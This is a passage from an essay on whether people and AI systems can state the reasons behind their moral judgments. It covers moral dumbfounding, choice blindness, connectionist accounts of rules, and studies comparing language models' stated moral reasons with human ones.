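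However, the students gave their verdicts first, so some may have doubted the story because they already disapproved of the act. Royzman and colleagues accept that people can infer harm from wrongness, but argue that someone who sincerely expects harm still has a reason to disapprove. That is a fair reply to the claim that people have no reasons, but an expectation formed after a verdict can't have caused that verdict.

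The figure of 1.9 per cent is also misleadingly low. Two of the four interviewees resolved their inconsistency only after a researcher drew attention to their earlier answers. Until then, they had held a verdict that their own stated principles didn't support, and correcting it later doesn't change how they reached it.

### Counting the dumbfounded

Cillian McHugh and colleagues repeated the original interviews and developed versions for larger groups. In *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (2017), they report that participants admitted having no reason in 17 per cent of cases and gave an unsupported declaration, such as "It's just wrong", in another 9 per cent. In a computer version, participants could choose the answer that the act was wrong but they couldn't think of a reason. Students chose it in 20 per cent of cases and online workers in 16 per cent.

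Unsupported declarations such as "It's immoral" are a doubtful sign of dumbfounding. Six of Royzman's students began with remarks like this, but when the interviewer asked them to elaborate, they explained that incest breaks a moral rule. That is a reason if they think breaking such a rule is wrong in itself. McHugh's later studies count people as dumbfounded only if they admit that they have no reason.

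McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or rationalizations*, object that Royzman gave people credit for any reason they endorsed. People can easily agree with a reason on a list even if it had nothing to do with their judgment. McHugh and colleagues instead checked whether people mentioned the reason themselves and applied it consistently elsewhere. By these stricter standards, 17 to 19 per cent of responses to the incest story still counted as dumbfounded. They calculated that Royzman's method had a false exclusion rate of 50 per cent, compared with less than 10 per cent for their own.

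These are better standards, but a person who thinks of a reason unaided may still have made it up. Applying the reason consistently is stronger evidence that it guides the person's judgments, because a reason that guides judgments should affect more than one of them.

McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, ran the computer version in China, India, and the Middle East and North Africa. Participants, most of whom had links to a university, read each story and three counterarguments, then chose one of three answers: there is nothing wrong with the act, it is wrong and they can give a valid reason, or it is wrong but they can't think of a reason. The table shows the percentage who chose the last answer. Participants in the Middle East and North Africa read milder stories in place of the ones about incest and cannibalism.

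| Act in the story | China (42 people) | India (181) | Mainly Middle East and North Africa (253) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing a drug to save a wife | 19.0 | 11.0 | 11.9 |
| Pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley and save five people | 21.4 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Sex between siblings | 16.7 | 18.2 | – |
| Eating part of a corpse | 31.0 | 24.3 | – |
| Breaking a promise to a dying mother | – | – | 8.7 |
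| Eating the family dog after a car kills it | – | – | 16.2 |

Another 123 Chinese students read only the story about the corpse, and 38 per cent of them chose the dumbfounded answer. In the four-story samples, 39 to 50 per cent of people chose it at least once.

The trolley figures are surprising because anyone who thinks it wrong to push the man has an obvious reason, that it kills him. Perhaps the counterarguments made people doubt that this reason was good enough. If so, people who said "I can't think of a reason" may have had one but doubted that the interviewer would accept it.

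Some people's answers also conflict with their own ratings. In the smaller Chinese sample, 28 of the 42 people chose one of the two answers that called Heinz's theft wrong, but immediately afterwards only ten rated it as wrong rather than neutral or right. At least 18 people therefore seem to have chosen an answer that didn't express their view. McHugh and colleagues tested whether the rates were significantly above zero, but confusion about the options or careless clicking can also produce a rate above zero.

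The learning process in McHugh's explanation of dumbfounding resembles training a network on verdicts alone. According to *Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)*, people learn to classify taboo acts as wrong without discussing why. When someone mentions incest, others express disgust and change the subject, which reinforces the verdict without teaching anyone a reason for it. In 2016, for example, a committee of the Scottish parliament took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalize incest between consenting adults.

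If this is right, some people do lack reasons, at least in the sense that nobody has given them any and they have never needed one. The explanation fits the incest story well but the trolley story less well. People often discuss why killing is wrong, yet the trolley story produced the highest rates in two of the three four-story samples.

Another approach is to make it harder for people to think. In *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task*, McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2023) predicted that people would give fewer reasons if they had to keep something else in mind. Even a clear effect would be difficult to interpret, because finding a reason one already has and making one up both take effort. In an earlier thesis, *It's wrong but I can't explain why!*, McHugh (2018) found only weak evidence across seven studies for this and another proposed explanation of dumbfounding.

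### Principles that people follow but can't state

To show that a reason is inaccessible, researchers need evidence of what produced a judgment that doesn't come from the person's own explanation. In 2006, Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser got this evidence by giving people pairs of dilemmas that worked like Guarini's contrast cases. If people judged the two dilemmas in a pair differently, the feature that varied was probably an operative reason. The researchers then asked them to justify the difference. The pairs tested three principles:

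- Causing harm by acting is worse than causing equal harm by failing to act.
- Harm that someone intends as a means to a goal is worse than equal harm that they only foresee.
- Harm that involves touching the victim is worse than equal harm that doesn't.

For example, someone can save five people by diverting a trolley onto a loop of track where a man is standing. In one version, the trolley stops because it hits the man, and in the other because it hits a heavy object behind him. He dies in both versions, but only the first plan depends on him being there.

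Most people could justify judging actions differently from failures to act. Far fewer could justify judging intended harm differently from foreseen harm, although their verdicts had followed that distinction. The share who could justify judging harm involving physical contact differently fell in between, and some people who realized that contact had influenced their verdicts doubted that it should have.

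The result for intention is good evidence that people can't always access the reasons for their moral judgments. The change in the case shifted their verdicts, but they couldn't say what about it mattered to them. With physical contact, people could identify a reason that had influenced their judgments but didn't consider it a good one, so knowing the reason wasn't enough to defend those judgments.

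People give different verdicts on the two loop cases, so they are sensitive to *some* difference between them. But they may be following the principle about intended harm, a cruder one about using people, or no general principle at all. Testing more pairs of cases could narrow this down. The small network for pleasure had the same limit, since its verdicts also fitted several theories.

Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, say that studies in which people can't give a rational basis for strong convictions are a central motivation for the view that moral judgments are quick, automatic and unconscious. The 2006 results support this view for only some principles. People could state the first principle when asked, although this doesn't prove that they had it consciously in mind when they judged.

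### Defending the opposite answer

*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) used a magic trick to change people's answers to a moral survey without their noticing. Any explanation of an answer changed this way would have to be wrong about how the person had reached it. The researchers stopped 160 people in a park in Sweden and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the rest rated current issues, such as whether governments should monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism.

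The survey was on a clipboard, and a lightly glued slip of paper covered some of the statements on the first page. When participants folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed statements with the opposite meaning. The researchers then asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of which now appeared next to reversed statements. For example, someone who had given a 9 to forbidding surveillance now found a 9 next to permitting it.

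Participants corrected slightly less than half of the reversed answers, usually assuming that they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Sixty-nine per cent missed at least one reversal. Participants missed nearly a third of the reversals even when their original answer was at the very end of the scale, and those who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals than others.

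Many participants then defended the reversed answers, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally against their original view at least once. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts and estimated each speaker's position on the same scale. Their estimates correlated at 0.71 with the reversed ratings that participants hadn't noticed, and at 0.59 with the unchanged ratings. Participants were therefore at least as clear when defending a view they hadn't expressed as when defending their own.

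These explanations were partly invented, since an argument for surveillance can't explain why someone had just opposed it. But the participants may already have believed the arguments they gave. Someone can think that surveillance catches terrorists but oppose it because it invades privacy, which matters more to them. When the trick reverses their answer, they can sincerely mention terrorism, but they are wrong to present it as the reason for their rating.

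Hall and colleagues use the term choice blindness for people's failure to notice that their choice has been changed. In the first experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces and then explained their choice while holding a photograph, which had sometimes been swapped for the one they had rejected. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that participants failed to notice 87 per cent of the swaps at the time. Some of them praised features that only the rejected face had. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) reports that other research groups have found the effect in a variety of areas.

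*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that researchers compared people's explanations of swapped choices with their explanations of real ones and found no significant difference in features such as certainty, detail and emotion. This suggests that people may invent explanations of their real choices too, but it doesn't establish that they do, because an invented explanation can sound just like an accurate one. Hall's trick also breaks the link between a person's judgment and what they have to explain, so it can't show how often that link is missing in ordinary life.

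### Is most reason-giving confabulation?

In *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), Haidt proposed the social intuitionist model, in which a moral judgment usually comes from a quick intuition and reasoning comes afterwards. An intuition is a judgment that appears in consciousness, with a feeling of good or bad, without any awareness of having weighed the evidence. In this model, private reasoning plays a small role, and people reason mostly to justify judgments they have already made, often to each other.

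Some independent evidence suggests that reasoning can follow a verdict in this way. *Moral judgment as information processing*, a review of the research, concludes that moral judgments can bias people's later reasoning even about matters that don't affect them personally.

But the experiments don't support the claim that *most* moral reason-giving is confabulation. In McHugh's studies, most people who called an act wrong said they could give a reason. They might have been inventing it, and counting the people who admit to having no reason can't rule that out. Cushman's participants could often identify the feature that had affected their judgments. Hall's participants invented explanations, but only after the experimenters had secretly changed their answers.

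Hall and colleagues also think their results pose a difficulty for Haidt. If moral judgments come from gut feelings, the reversed statements should have felt wrong to participants, but many did not notice the reversal. Haidt could reply that people may not have the same gut reaction to a survey statement as to actual wrongdoing.

A more basic problem is that a judgment can be quick and unconscious and still be based on reasons. The network judging Jill's case reaches a verdict in a single forward pass, with no reasoning in Haidt's sense, yet its verdict depends on whether she used more force than she needed.

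### Principles in the structure of a system

In *Morphological rationalism and the psychology of moral judgment* (2007), the philosophers Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons defend moral reason-giving against Haidt. They argue that the information in moral principles can be built into the lasting structure of a person's mind, which is what "morphological" refers to. The principles help to produce judgments automatically, without the person bringing them to mind. On this view, someone who later states such a principle is describing what guided the judgment, not confabulating.

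In their book proposal *Illuminating Reasons*, Horgan and Timmons explain that the idea comes from connectionism. In 1996, Horgan and John Tienson examined how people plan and update their beliefs when almost anything they know could be relevant. A system that had to represent and check each relevant fact would never finish, like Dennett's robot with the bomb. They concluded that the system's lasting structure must take account of most of this information automatically.

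Jill's network shows how a system can act on a principle without representing it at the time. The weights that let excessive force cancel self-defence stay the same from case to case, but no unit or pattern of activity represents that principle.

Horgan and Timmons compare moral judgment to getting a joke. A joke may depend on a great deal of background knowledge, and people laugh without running through it. But they aren't puzzled about why they laughed, and they can usually explain if someone asks.

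Their moral example is Nicholas, a professor with an article due the next day. As he leaves his office for the library, he sees Tom, a struggling student, coming up the stairs. Nicholas could slip away, but after a moment's hesitation he goes back to help Tom prepare for an exam. He knows that Tom needs a C to graduate and start a job, that Tom has missed appointments but is basically decent, and that the editors can cope with a short delay. He doesn't think about most of this before deciding.

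Horgan and Timmons think that if someone asked Nicholas for a principle, he would say that, other things being equal, it is better to help with something as important as a student's future than to keep a minor commitment. They think he would also say that this principle explained his decision, although he hadn't rehearsed it. Haidt would have to treat that explanation as an invention. Nicholas is imaginary, so his answer is evidence only if real people's reports of this kind are reliable.

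Horgan and Timmons are cautious generalists. They think moral principles have exceptions too varied for anyone to replace the principles with exceptionless rules. Particularists could agree and still ask how much of the judgment the stated principle explains. Nicholas's principle holds only "other things being equal", and his judgment of whether other things are equal depends heavily on what he knows about Tom and the editors. Horgan and Timmons accept that people usually state only the most salient parts of their reasons.

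### What would count against morphological rationalism

Horgan and Timmons's main evidence is that giving reasons feels "nonjarring", meaning that when people explain a moral judgment, the explanation seems to fit their experience of making it. Hall's experiment poses a problem for this argument because many participants explained a view opposite to their own and noticed nothing jarring. An explanation can therefore feel right and still be false. Horgan and Timmons acknowledge that people sometimes confabulate, but they need some way other than this feeling to tell when.

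Changing the case would be a better test. If Nicholas's principle guided him, he should be less willing to stay when Tom has already passed the course, or when missing the deadline would cost a colleague their job. If his decision changed only when Tom had already seen him in the corridor, and not when the stakes changed, the principle would seem invented. Cushman tested real people this way, using pairs of cases, and the results are mixed for morphological rationalism. People's verdicts on intended harm fit a principle that guides them automatically, but many couldn't state that principle, whereas Horgan and Timmons think people can usually give the reasons that guided them.

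The theory may also be hard to test, because any consistent set of verdicts fits some principle, and a defender could always say that the principle is in the person's structure. To test it, researchers have to state a principle before they see the verdicts on new cases. It would count against the theory if no principle short enough for a person to state could predict those verdicts, as might be true of the network with 529 weights and thresholds.

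The philosopher Christian Miller considers Horgan and Timmons's account more plausible than Haidt's, but warns that it may lead to scepticism about whether people know their own motives. As part of the evidence, he cites a review of 48 studies of whether bystanders help more when they are alone or in a group. In studies where the other group members were working for the researchers, 75 per cent of participants who were alone helped, compared with less than 53 per cent of those in groups. In studies where everyone in the group was a real participant, the figures were 50 and 22 per cent.

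Few people would offer "there were others in the room" as a moral reason for not helping. But a tendency to hold back when others are present could be part of the mind's structure and work as automatically as a principle about duty. So even if something in the structure of Nicholas's mind produced his decision, it might have been a wish to avoid guilt, and he could be wrong about his motive even if he sincerely cited Tom's future.

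Miller mentions a possible reply, based on Hanno Sauer's work, that people may be able to recall a principle because they once learned it consciously and then practised it until it became automatic. That would explain how the reason people give could match the one behind their judgment other than by luck. If the reply is right, people should also be better at stating principles they were taught in words than principles they picked up from cases. None of these experiments compared the two, because the researchers didn't record how participants had learned to judge.

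## How a learned pattern could become a reason that can be stated

People may be able to state a moral principle because they first learned it in words. Someone who learned only from cases, as Guarini's networks did, would need another way to put the pattern they learned into words. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about what that could be.

Suppose Nora judges it permissible to unplug Thomson's violinist, who will die without the use of her kidneys. When a friend asks why, she says that people may free themselves from a burden that someone else imposed on them. The friend then describes a case in which Jill kills Jack to escape an imposed burden. Nora judges this impermissible, although her reason seems to permit it. Guarini trained a network to give the same two verdicts.

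### Reading out what is already there

The reason may already be in the network, and a second process would only have to find it and put it into words. This process could make the standards implicit in Guarini's network explicit by running the network on altered versions of a case.

Nora's verdicts fit a simple score. Freedom from a burden adds 1, killing subtracts 2, and an act is permissible if the total is above zero. A process with no access to these numbers could still recover them:

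1. Run the network on the killing that frees Jill. The score is 1 − 2 = −1.
2. Remove the freedom and run it again. The score is −2, so the freedom had added 1.
3. Restore the freedom and change the killing to allowing Jack to die. The score is 1, so the killing had subtracted 2.
4. Try other cases to check that each feature keeps its direction.
5. Put the result into words: "Escaping a burden counts in favour of an act, but killing counts against it and matters more."

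Nora would arrive at her own reason if she stopped after step 2. To complete the remaining steps, she would have to apply her moral judgment to imagined cases, remember the results and have words for the features.

Guarini ran tests like these on the network from outside. In the 2013 paper on similarity and coherence, Guarini suggests that higher-order processes could also use the network's similarity space to reason from one case to another. Such a process might look for a familiar case close to the new one and output it. Nora could then say, "That's more like smothering the violinist than unplugging him." This stated reason contains no general standard, so particularists could accept it.

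It is hard to tell whether a stated reason was read from the network or is just a good guess, because a process given only the case and the verdict could produce the same sentence. The two networks for pleasure gave identical scores by different routes, and a process given only the scores would have to explain both in the same way. A better test would be to change how a network reaches its verdict while keeping the verdict the same. If the explanation doesn't change, it wasn't based on the network's workings.

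### Redescribing a skill

Clark and Karmiloff-Smith (1993), in *The Cognizer's Innards*, proposed that human minds, unlike ordinary networks, recode knowledge they already use successfully into a form that their other processes can use. Annette Karmiloff-Smith, a developmental psychologist, called this representational redescription.

The learner first masters a task with a procedure that runs as a whole, so other mental processes cannot use its parts. The mind then recodes the procedure in a simpler and more abstract form, which loses some detail. The original remains, and other mental processes can use the new version, though the learner is not yet conscious of it. Further recoding makes the knowledge conscious and eventually lets the learner put it into words.

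Redescription can make performance worse for a while. In *If You Want to Get Ahead, Get a Theory* (1974), Karmiloff-Smith and Bärbel Inhelder asked children to balance blocks on a narrow bar, including some with a hidden weight at one end. Children of four or five often managed by feel. Slightly older children did worse because they had acquired a theory that things balance in the middle. They placed every block at its midpoint, and when the weighted ones fell off, they declared them impossible to balance. By eight or nine, children could balance both kinds.

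Standard network training has no equivalent of redescription. The weights stop changing once the error reaches zero, which is roughly when redescription begins in Karmiloff-Smith's account. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith concluded that the networks of the time had reached only the first stage, where knowledge guided their performance but they could not examine or reuse it.

If moral learning works like block balancing, Nora's sentence about burdens could be her version of "things balance in the middle". Her sentence sums up many judgments in one idea but leaves out killing. For a while, she might even judge Jill's killing permissible because her new theory implies it, then return to her old verdict with a better theory. Block balancing can't show whether moral development follows this course, so that would have to be tested separately.

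### Broadcasting to the whole system

Wendell Wallach, Stan Franklin and Colin Allen (2010) proposed another mechanism in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making in Human and Artificial Agents*. Their model uses LIDA, a computer architecture that Franklin developed from Bernard Baars's global workspace theory. In that theory, many specialized unconscious processes run at the same time, and information becomes conscious when the system broadcasts it to all of them.

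LIDA repeats the following cycle several times a second:

1. Perception and memory build up a model of the current situation.
2. Attention processes pick out parts of the model, form coalitions around them and compete.
3. The system broadcasts the content of the winning coalition.
4. Other processes respond. Memory systems learn from the content, and some possible actions become more active.
5. The system selects an action.

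A difficult decision takes many cycles. One broadcast might carry the proposal to unplug the violinist, the next the objection that he will die, and another the reply that Nora never agreed to be connected to him. The system acts when a proposal has gone unopposed for long enough. If the processes that produce speech also receive the broadcasts, Nora can report the considerations they carried.

This would explain why Nora's reason is incomplete. She can report a consideration that won the competition for attention, but one that lost may still have influenced her. She also can't report the weights, because only contents such as "He will die" can be broadcast, and a weight is not a content. She could discover the −2 that killing contributes to her verdict only by comparing cases.

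All these proposals add something to a skill that already exists. In *Transformative Embodied Cognition*, Ward objects to a similar tendency in work on how bodily skills shape the mind. Drawing on the philosopher Matthew Boyle, Ward contrasts "additive" views, which treat reasoning as a separate layer above our skills, with "transformative" views, on which reasoning changes the skills themselves. If learning to give reasons changes the skill, Nora may have no earlier judgment left to report, because being able to think about killing and burdens has changed what she notices in the case.

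### Conscious, operative and justifying reasons

Even a successful broadcast shows only that a reason is available to consciousness, not that it produced the judgment or justifies it. Nora's judgments can illustrate each of these properties separately.

- **Conscious only.** Nora thinks the violinist's fame is a reason not to unplug him. But she would reach the same verdict about an unknown plumber, and fame makes no moral difference.
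- **Operative only.** Her friend says that Jill "kills" Jack, and the bluntness of the word makes Nora's verdict harsher. She doesn't notice the effect, and the friend's choice of word has no bearing on what Jill did.
- **Justifying only.** Jill could have escaped the burden by waiting an hour. This helps to make the killing wrong, but Nora overlooks it, so it neither occurs to her nor affects her verdict.

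Since each property can occur without the other two, none of them entails another.

Justification can concern what makes an act wrong or what warrants someone in judging it wrong, a distinction Cullity (2018) draws in *As You Were*. If a person has good grounds for believing that an act causes distress when it doesn't, their judgment that the act is wrong may be warranted even though nothing makes it wrong. An act can also be wrong when the person judging it has no good grounds for thinking so. A perfect read-out of Nora's operative reason would not establish either kind of justification.

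### Rules as summaries of past verdicts

Nora's sentence may only summarize the verdicts she has given so far, rather than describe anything inside her. In *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955), Rawls called this the summary view of rules and contrasted it with the view that rules define a practice, as the rules of baseball do. Anyone with a list of Nora's verdicts could write the summary without knowing how she reached them.

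Churchland described a stated rule as a one-dimensional projection of a many-dimensional solid. As in a shadow, two points that are far apart in the solid can fall on the same spot in the projection. The rule "People may free themselves from imposed burdens" distinguishes acts only by whether they end a burden. Unplugging the violinist and killing Jack both end one, so they are the same under the rule, although Nora judges them differently.

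Such a summary can be accurate for years and then fail. Suppose Nora has judged 20 cases in which someone escapes an imposed burden. She approved of the 19 in which the person walked away or let something happen, and disapproved of the one in which the person killed someone. Her rule matches 19 of the 20 verdicts. If the next ten cases are all killings, it could be wrong about all ten, even though her way of judging hasn't changed.

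Tsu thinks summary rules are useful to individuals mainly in emergencies, when there is no time to deliberate. That is plausible for familiar emergencies, but emergencies are often unusual, and a summary of past cases is most likely to mislead in unusual situations.

### Making reasons together

In *Connectionism, Moral Cognition, and Collaborative Problem Solving* (1996), Andy Clark argued that people need maxims, or summary rules, to solve moral problems together. He agrees that no list of them could capture everything a trained network has learned, but thinks that describing this knowledge is not the main purpose of maxims.

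Tsu recounts one of Clark's examples, a disagreement at a multicultural school. Muslim parents want their daughter excused from events that would put her physically close to boys, while the head teacher is inclined to let the girl decide. Clark thinks the only solution is for both sides to state the principles behind their views. Those principles may conflict, but Clark thinks an informed debate has to start with stating them.

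If the parents say only "she can't go" and the teacher says only "it's up to her," they have nothing to discuss. If the parents explain that they are concerned about physical contact with boys, the teacher learns what might change their verdict. They might accept a girls-only event, and the daughter could still choose whether to attend. But the stated reason is useful in this way only if it is close to the operative reason. A girls-only event won't help if the parents' real worry is that their daughter will come home late.

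Clark's *Word and Action* (2000) gives language a deeper role, in which it changes what an individual can learn. Learning methods that start without knowledge of a subject tend to find only fairly superficial regularities. Labels can reveal deeper ones. A nine-to-king run of playing cards and a ten-to-ace run contain different cards, but a player who labels both "straight" can see at once that they share a pattern.

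Clark supports this with an experiment by Thompson, Oden and Boysen on chimpanzees. The chimpanzees learned to associate one plastic token with pairs of identical objects, such as two cups, and another with pairs of different objects, such as a cup and a shoe. They could then judge relations between relations, such as that a pair of cups is like a pair of shoes because the objects within each pair are the same. Chimpanzees without the token training couldn't learn to do this. Clark conjectures that each pair brings a token to mind, so the animal only has to judge whether the two remembered tokens are the same.

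This suggests a way around Guarini's problem with the cases of rape and enslavement, whose descriptions shared no features. If other people teach a learner to call both a violation of autonomy, the two cases gain a common feature that ordinary training can use. Earlier generations discovered the concept and passed down the word for it, so the learner doesn't have to discover it.

Clark also thinks words help people who have finished learning. Putting a complicated thought into a sentence lets a person return to it, compare it with others and criticize it. Clark therefore disagrees with Churchland's description of rules as a pale reflection of moral character. He compares it to calling a plough a pale reflection of a farmer's ability to farm, when the plough is a tool the farmer uses.

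Clark credits Bruce Hunter with the objection that labels may help people evaluate what others do even if no rule guides their own actions. Clark answers that people also evaluate themselves. Someone who has settled on a plan may ask how they would feel if another person did the same, or whether the plan is cowardly or greedy. In doing so, they use criteria from public argument to control their own conduct.

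Wheeler (2004) sees much merit in Clark's treatment of such silent rehearsal of language but thinks it still has significant difficulties. Clark's comparison with a plough seems to fit spoken and written sentences better than silent ones. A farmer can't plough a field by imagining a plough, but Nora can test her plan against a rule without saying or writing anything.

Labels can also sway people without giving them a good reason, because the process that lets people see a hidden similarity can also make them see one that isn't there. American law recognized a right to refuse life-prolonging treatment, and by 1990 some people were calling it a "right to die". Clark, following Carl Wellman, notes that the new name can lead people to argue for physician-assisted suicide. The argument may be sound, but renaming the right added no fact about patients or doctors.

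### What Churchland concedes

Churchland begins the reply, first published in 2000, by conceding that an account of moral cognition that considers only brain mechanisms "will be missing something vital". Language and rules let people accumulate moral knowledge over many lifetimes, discuss how to apply it, and identify and punish violations consistently.

However, Churchland treats moral rules as aids outside the brain. Someone adding large numbers on paper writes down the 6 and carries the 1 because paper keeps track of digits more reliably than the brain does. Moral rules and arguments help in a similar way, and people typically turn to them only when their ordinary dealings have gone wrong. Rules are also useless to anyone who can't already recognize what they are about. "Don't steal" can't guide someone who can't tell a theft from a loan, and telling them apart depends on trained prototypes.

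Churchland also denies that language created moral reasoning, again pointing to social animals that manage without language. The laws in Exodus contain nothing about the proper care of children, although even baboons look after their young faithfully. If the people who lived under those laws also looked after their children, this supports Churchland's view that stated rules cover only part of what a community knows how to do.

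In Churchland's account, scattered judgments can become unified without words when feedback connections bring several kinds of case under one existing prototype. For example, Nora might come to see both Jill and herself, attached to the violinist, as captives, and only later find the word. In *Neurophilosophy at Work*, Churchland treats writing down axioms for a subject as one minor instance of this process.

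Clark (2000), in *Making Moral Space*, accepts much of this, including the point that rules are useless without trained recognition. But Clark thinks an animal that gets along well with its group is not yet engaged in morality, because moral thought requires giving reasons, asking whether one's own desires are acceptable and looking for solutions that take account of other people's points of view. Clark argues that this practice would not exist without language, just as options trading would not exist without financial institutions.

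Clark acknowledges that the chimpanzee and number examples give this claim only weak support, since neither is about morality. Clark also suspects that the choice between the two views may be a moral question rather than a scientific one, because it depends on which parts of moral life matter most.

That seems right about the word "moral", but one part of the dispute is empirical. Churchland thinks people must recognize a category before a rule about it can help them, while Clark thinks people can recognize some categories only after learning their names. Both claims can be true of different categories. People might recognize theft without having a name for it, but need the name to recognize a conflict of interest. Researchers could test this by teaching two groups the same cases, giving only one group a label, and comparing how the two groups judge new cases.

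### Would a parable do?

Tsu accepts that connectionism gives no reason to push summary rules aside, but denies that people need them to solve moral problems together. The Muslim parents might explain themselves by telling a story from scripture or by citing considerations specific to their daughter. Tsu quotes the philosopher David McNaughton, who says that the great moral teachers used parables and paradoxes to help people see the world in new ways. On this view, people need better moral vision rather than better principles.

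This is a good objection to Clark's claim about the school. The parents could say, "It's the dancing with boys that worries us," which identifies what matters in this case without stating a principle. But a parable alone would probably not be enough. If the head teacher heard a story about modesty and then asked whether a girls-only event would be all right, someone would still have to explain which part of the story applied.

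The objection is weaker against Clark's position in 2000. Parables also use words, and a listener who learns to call someone a "good Samaritan" gains a label for recognizing similar cases. So Tsu shows that public reasoning can work without general rules, but not that it can work without language. Particularists can accept both conclusions. Tsu also points out that even if summary rules were useful in every debate, they wouldn't necessarily determine what anyone perceives as right or wrong.

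### When the words and the verdict disagree

Nora judges Jill's killing impermissible, even though the reason she gives would permit it. The accounts differ in how they explain this conflict and in what they predict will happen when she thinks about it further.

| Account | Why they disagree | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Reading out the pattern | The read-out missed the effect of killing | The stated reason, once Nora compares more cases |
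| Summarizing past verdicts | The old cases included too few killings | The rule, which gains an exception as she judges more killings |
| Making reasons in public talk | Nora offered the reason to someone who can now hold her to it | The reason, the verdict or both, depending on the discussion |

The versions of the read-out account differ in how they affect the verdict. Simple reading out leaves it unchanged. Redescription lets Nora's new theory override her verdict for a time, as the theory about midpoints did with the blocks. In the broadcast model, the friend's question could bring the killing to her attention, and every process that receives this information could then respond to it, so her verdict might change even if nobody argued with her.

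The disagreement is not a problem for the summary account. A forecaster who has said "it rarely rains in May" doesn't have to deny that it is raining. Nora can likewise keep her verdict and treat her rule as a generalization with an exception. But then she can't use the rule to defend her judgment about the violinist, because a summary of her past verdicts doesn't show that any of them was correct.

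Discussing the cases with others makes the conflict harder to ignore. Nora's friend can ask why being free of a burden excuses one death and not the other. Nora might answer that unplugging only allows the violinist to die. If the friend replies that Nora would still be causing his death, Nora may decide the distinction is weaker than she thought and either permit both acts or forbid both. Clark's account explains why the discussion could change her mind, but does not predict which view she would adopt.

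An experiment could separate these predictions. Researchers could ask people to judge both cases and state a reason. Some would then compare more cases alone, while others would discuss the pair with someone who disagrees. Several weeks later, everyone would judge new cases that differ in the same way. If people had only been describing a pattern they had already learned, both groups should give better explanations, but their verdicts should change little. If discussion creates new reasons, the discussion group's verdicts should change more, including on cases that nobody had discussed.

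The study would also need a group whose partners disagreed without giving reasons. Pressure from an interviewer led Royzman's students to stop mentioning reasons they still believed, so a change after a discussion may be only deference.

The accounts could also be true of Nora at different times. Her first statement about burdens might be a poor summary that didn't influence her verdicts. But once she has defended it to her friend, she may begin to apply it, and each case she judges by it gives her practice in judging that way. Eventually the statement could accurately describe the reason behind her verdicts, because it helped to create that reason.

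## Whether the reasons language models give match what decides their judgments

Language models learn verdicts and reasons together, because people who write about right and wrong usually give both. A model can therefore give a sensible reason for a verdict that was actually based on something else, as people sometimes do. But researchers can edit a case and rerun the model as often as they like, so it is easier to check a model's stated reasons against what affected its verdict than it is to check a person's.

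### The same verdict for different reasons

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, compared the reasons that people and models chose for their verdicts on 500 short cases from the ETHICS benchmark. Three people from a pool of five judged each case, and seven models followed the same instructions. In the everyday cases, each person or model that judged an act wrong also chose one or more of ten principles based on Ross's duties, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth and keeping promises.

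The three most capable models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, matched the majority's verdict in 88 to 89 per cent of cases. Pairs of people agreed about 88 per cent of the time, although matching a majority is easier than matching one person.

To compare the principles, Machidon and colleagues used the Jaccard overlap:

overlap = principles on both lists ÷ principles on at least one list

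Suppose Jill breaks a promise to drive Jack to hospital. Ann chooses harm and promise-keeping, and a model chooses harm and respect. They share one of the three principles chosen between them, so their overlap is 0.33. Ben chooses only harm, which gives him an overlap of 0.5 with Ann. Extra principles lower the score, so a model that chose harm, promise-keeping, respect and honesty would also score only 0.5 with Ann, even though it found both of her principles.

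In the everyday cases, the average overlap between a person and a model was only 0.350, including the four weaker models, but the average between two people was only 0.420. The table gives these figures and those for two other kinds of case, in which people judged whether an excuse was reasonable or whether someone deserved something. The first two rows show overlap, and the others show how often two judges chose the same option.

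| What they chose | Two people | A person and a model | Two of the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles in everyday cases | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 |
| Principles in cases about excuses | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 |
| Main fault or merit of an excuse | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 |
| Reason in cases about desert | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 |

In every row, the figure for a person and a model is between 83 and 89 per cent of the figure for two people. People don't usually choose the same principles to explain the same verdict, and this accounts for most of the gap between an overlap of 0.350 and complete overlap.

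The models differed from people in a consistent direction, which is harder to dismiss. In the cases about excuses, people most often called the excuse irrelevant (37.9 per cent of the time), while the most capable models most often called it morally wrong (57.0 per cent). In one case, someone who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth answers, "No because I stole this car." Everyone rejected this excuse, but two of the three people marked it as irrelevant to the toll, while every model marked it as morally wrong.

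Theft is morally wrong, so the models' answer is understandable. A more ordinary case, in which someone who is supposed to walk the dog soon refuses because they walked him yesterday, is better evidence of a habit. All three people called this irrelevant, but several models called it morally wrong. Still, the five people had similar Central European backgrounds, so some of the difference may reflect their own habits.

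Machidon and colleagues treat the chosen principles as what people and models *express*, without claiming that these principles caused the verdicts. In the toll booth case, the reason a model gives could differ from what decided its verdict. If the driver had borrowed the car instead of stealing it, the excuse would be just as bad. If a model still rejected the excuse, then the theft was not necessary for its verdict, even if it had given wrongdoing as the reason.

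### Mature moral language

Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, argue that language models have learned to sound morally mature without reasoning maturely. They gave 13 models six dilemmas, including the Heinz dilemma and the trolley problem, and had other models classify more than 600 answers by Kohlberg's stages of moral development. People at Stage 1 reason about avoiding punishment, those at Stage 4 appeal to rules and social order, and those at Stages 5 and 6 appeal to abstract principles such as rights and human dignity.

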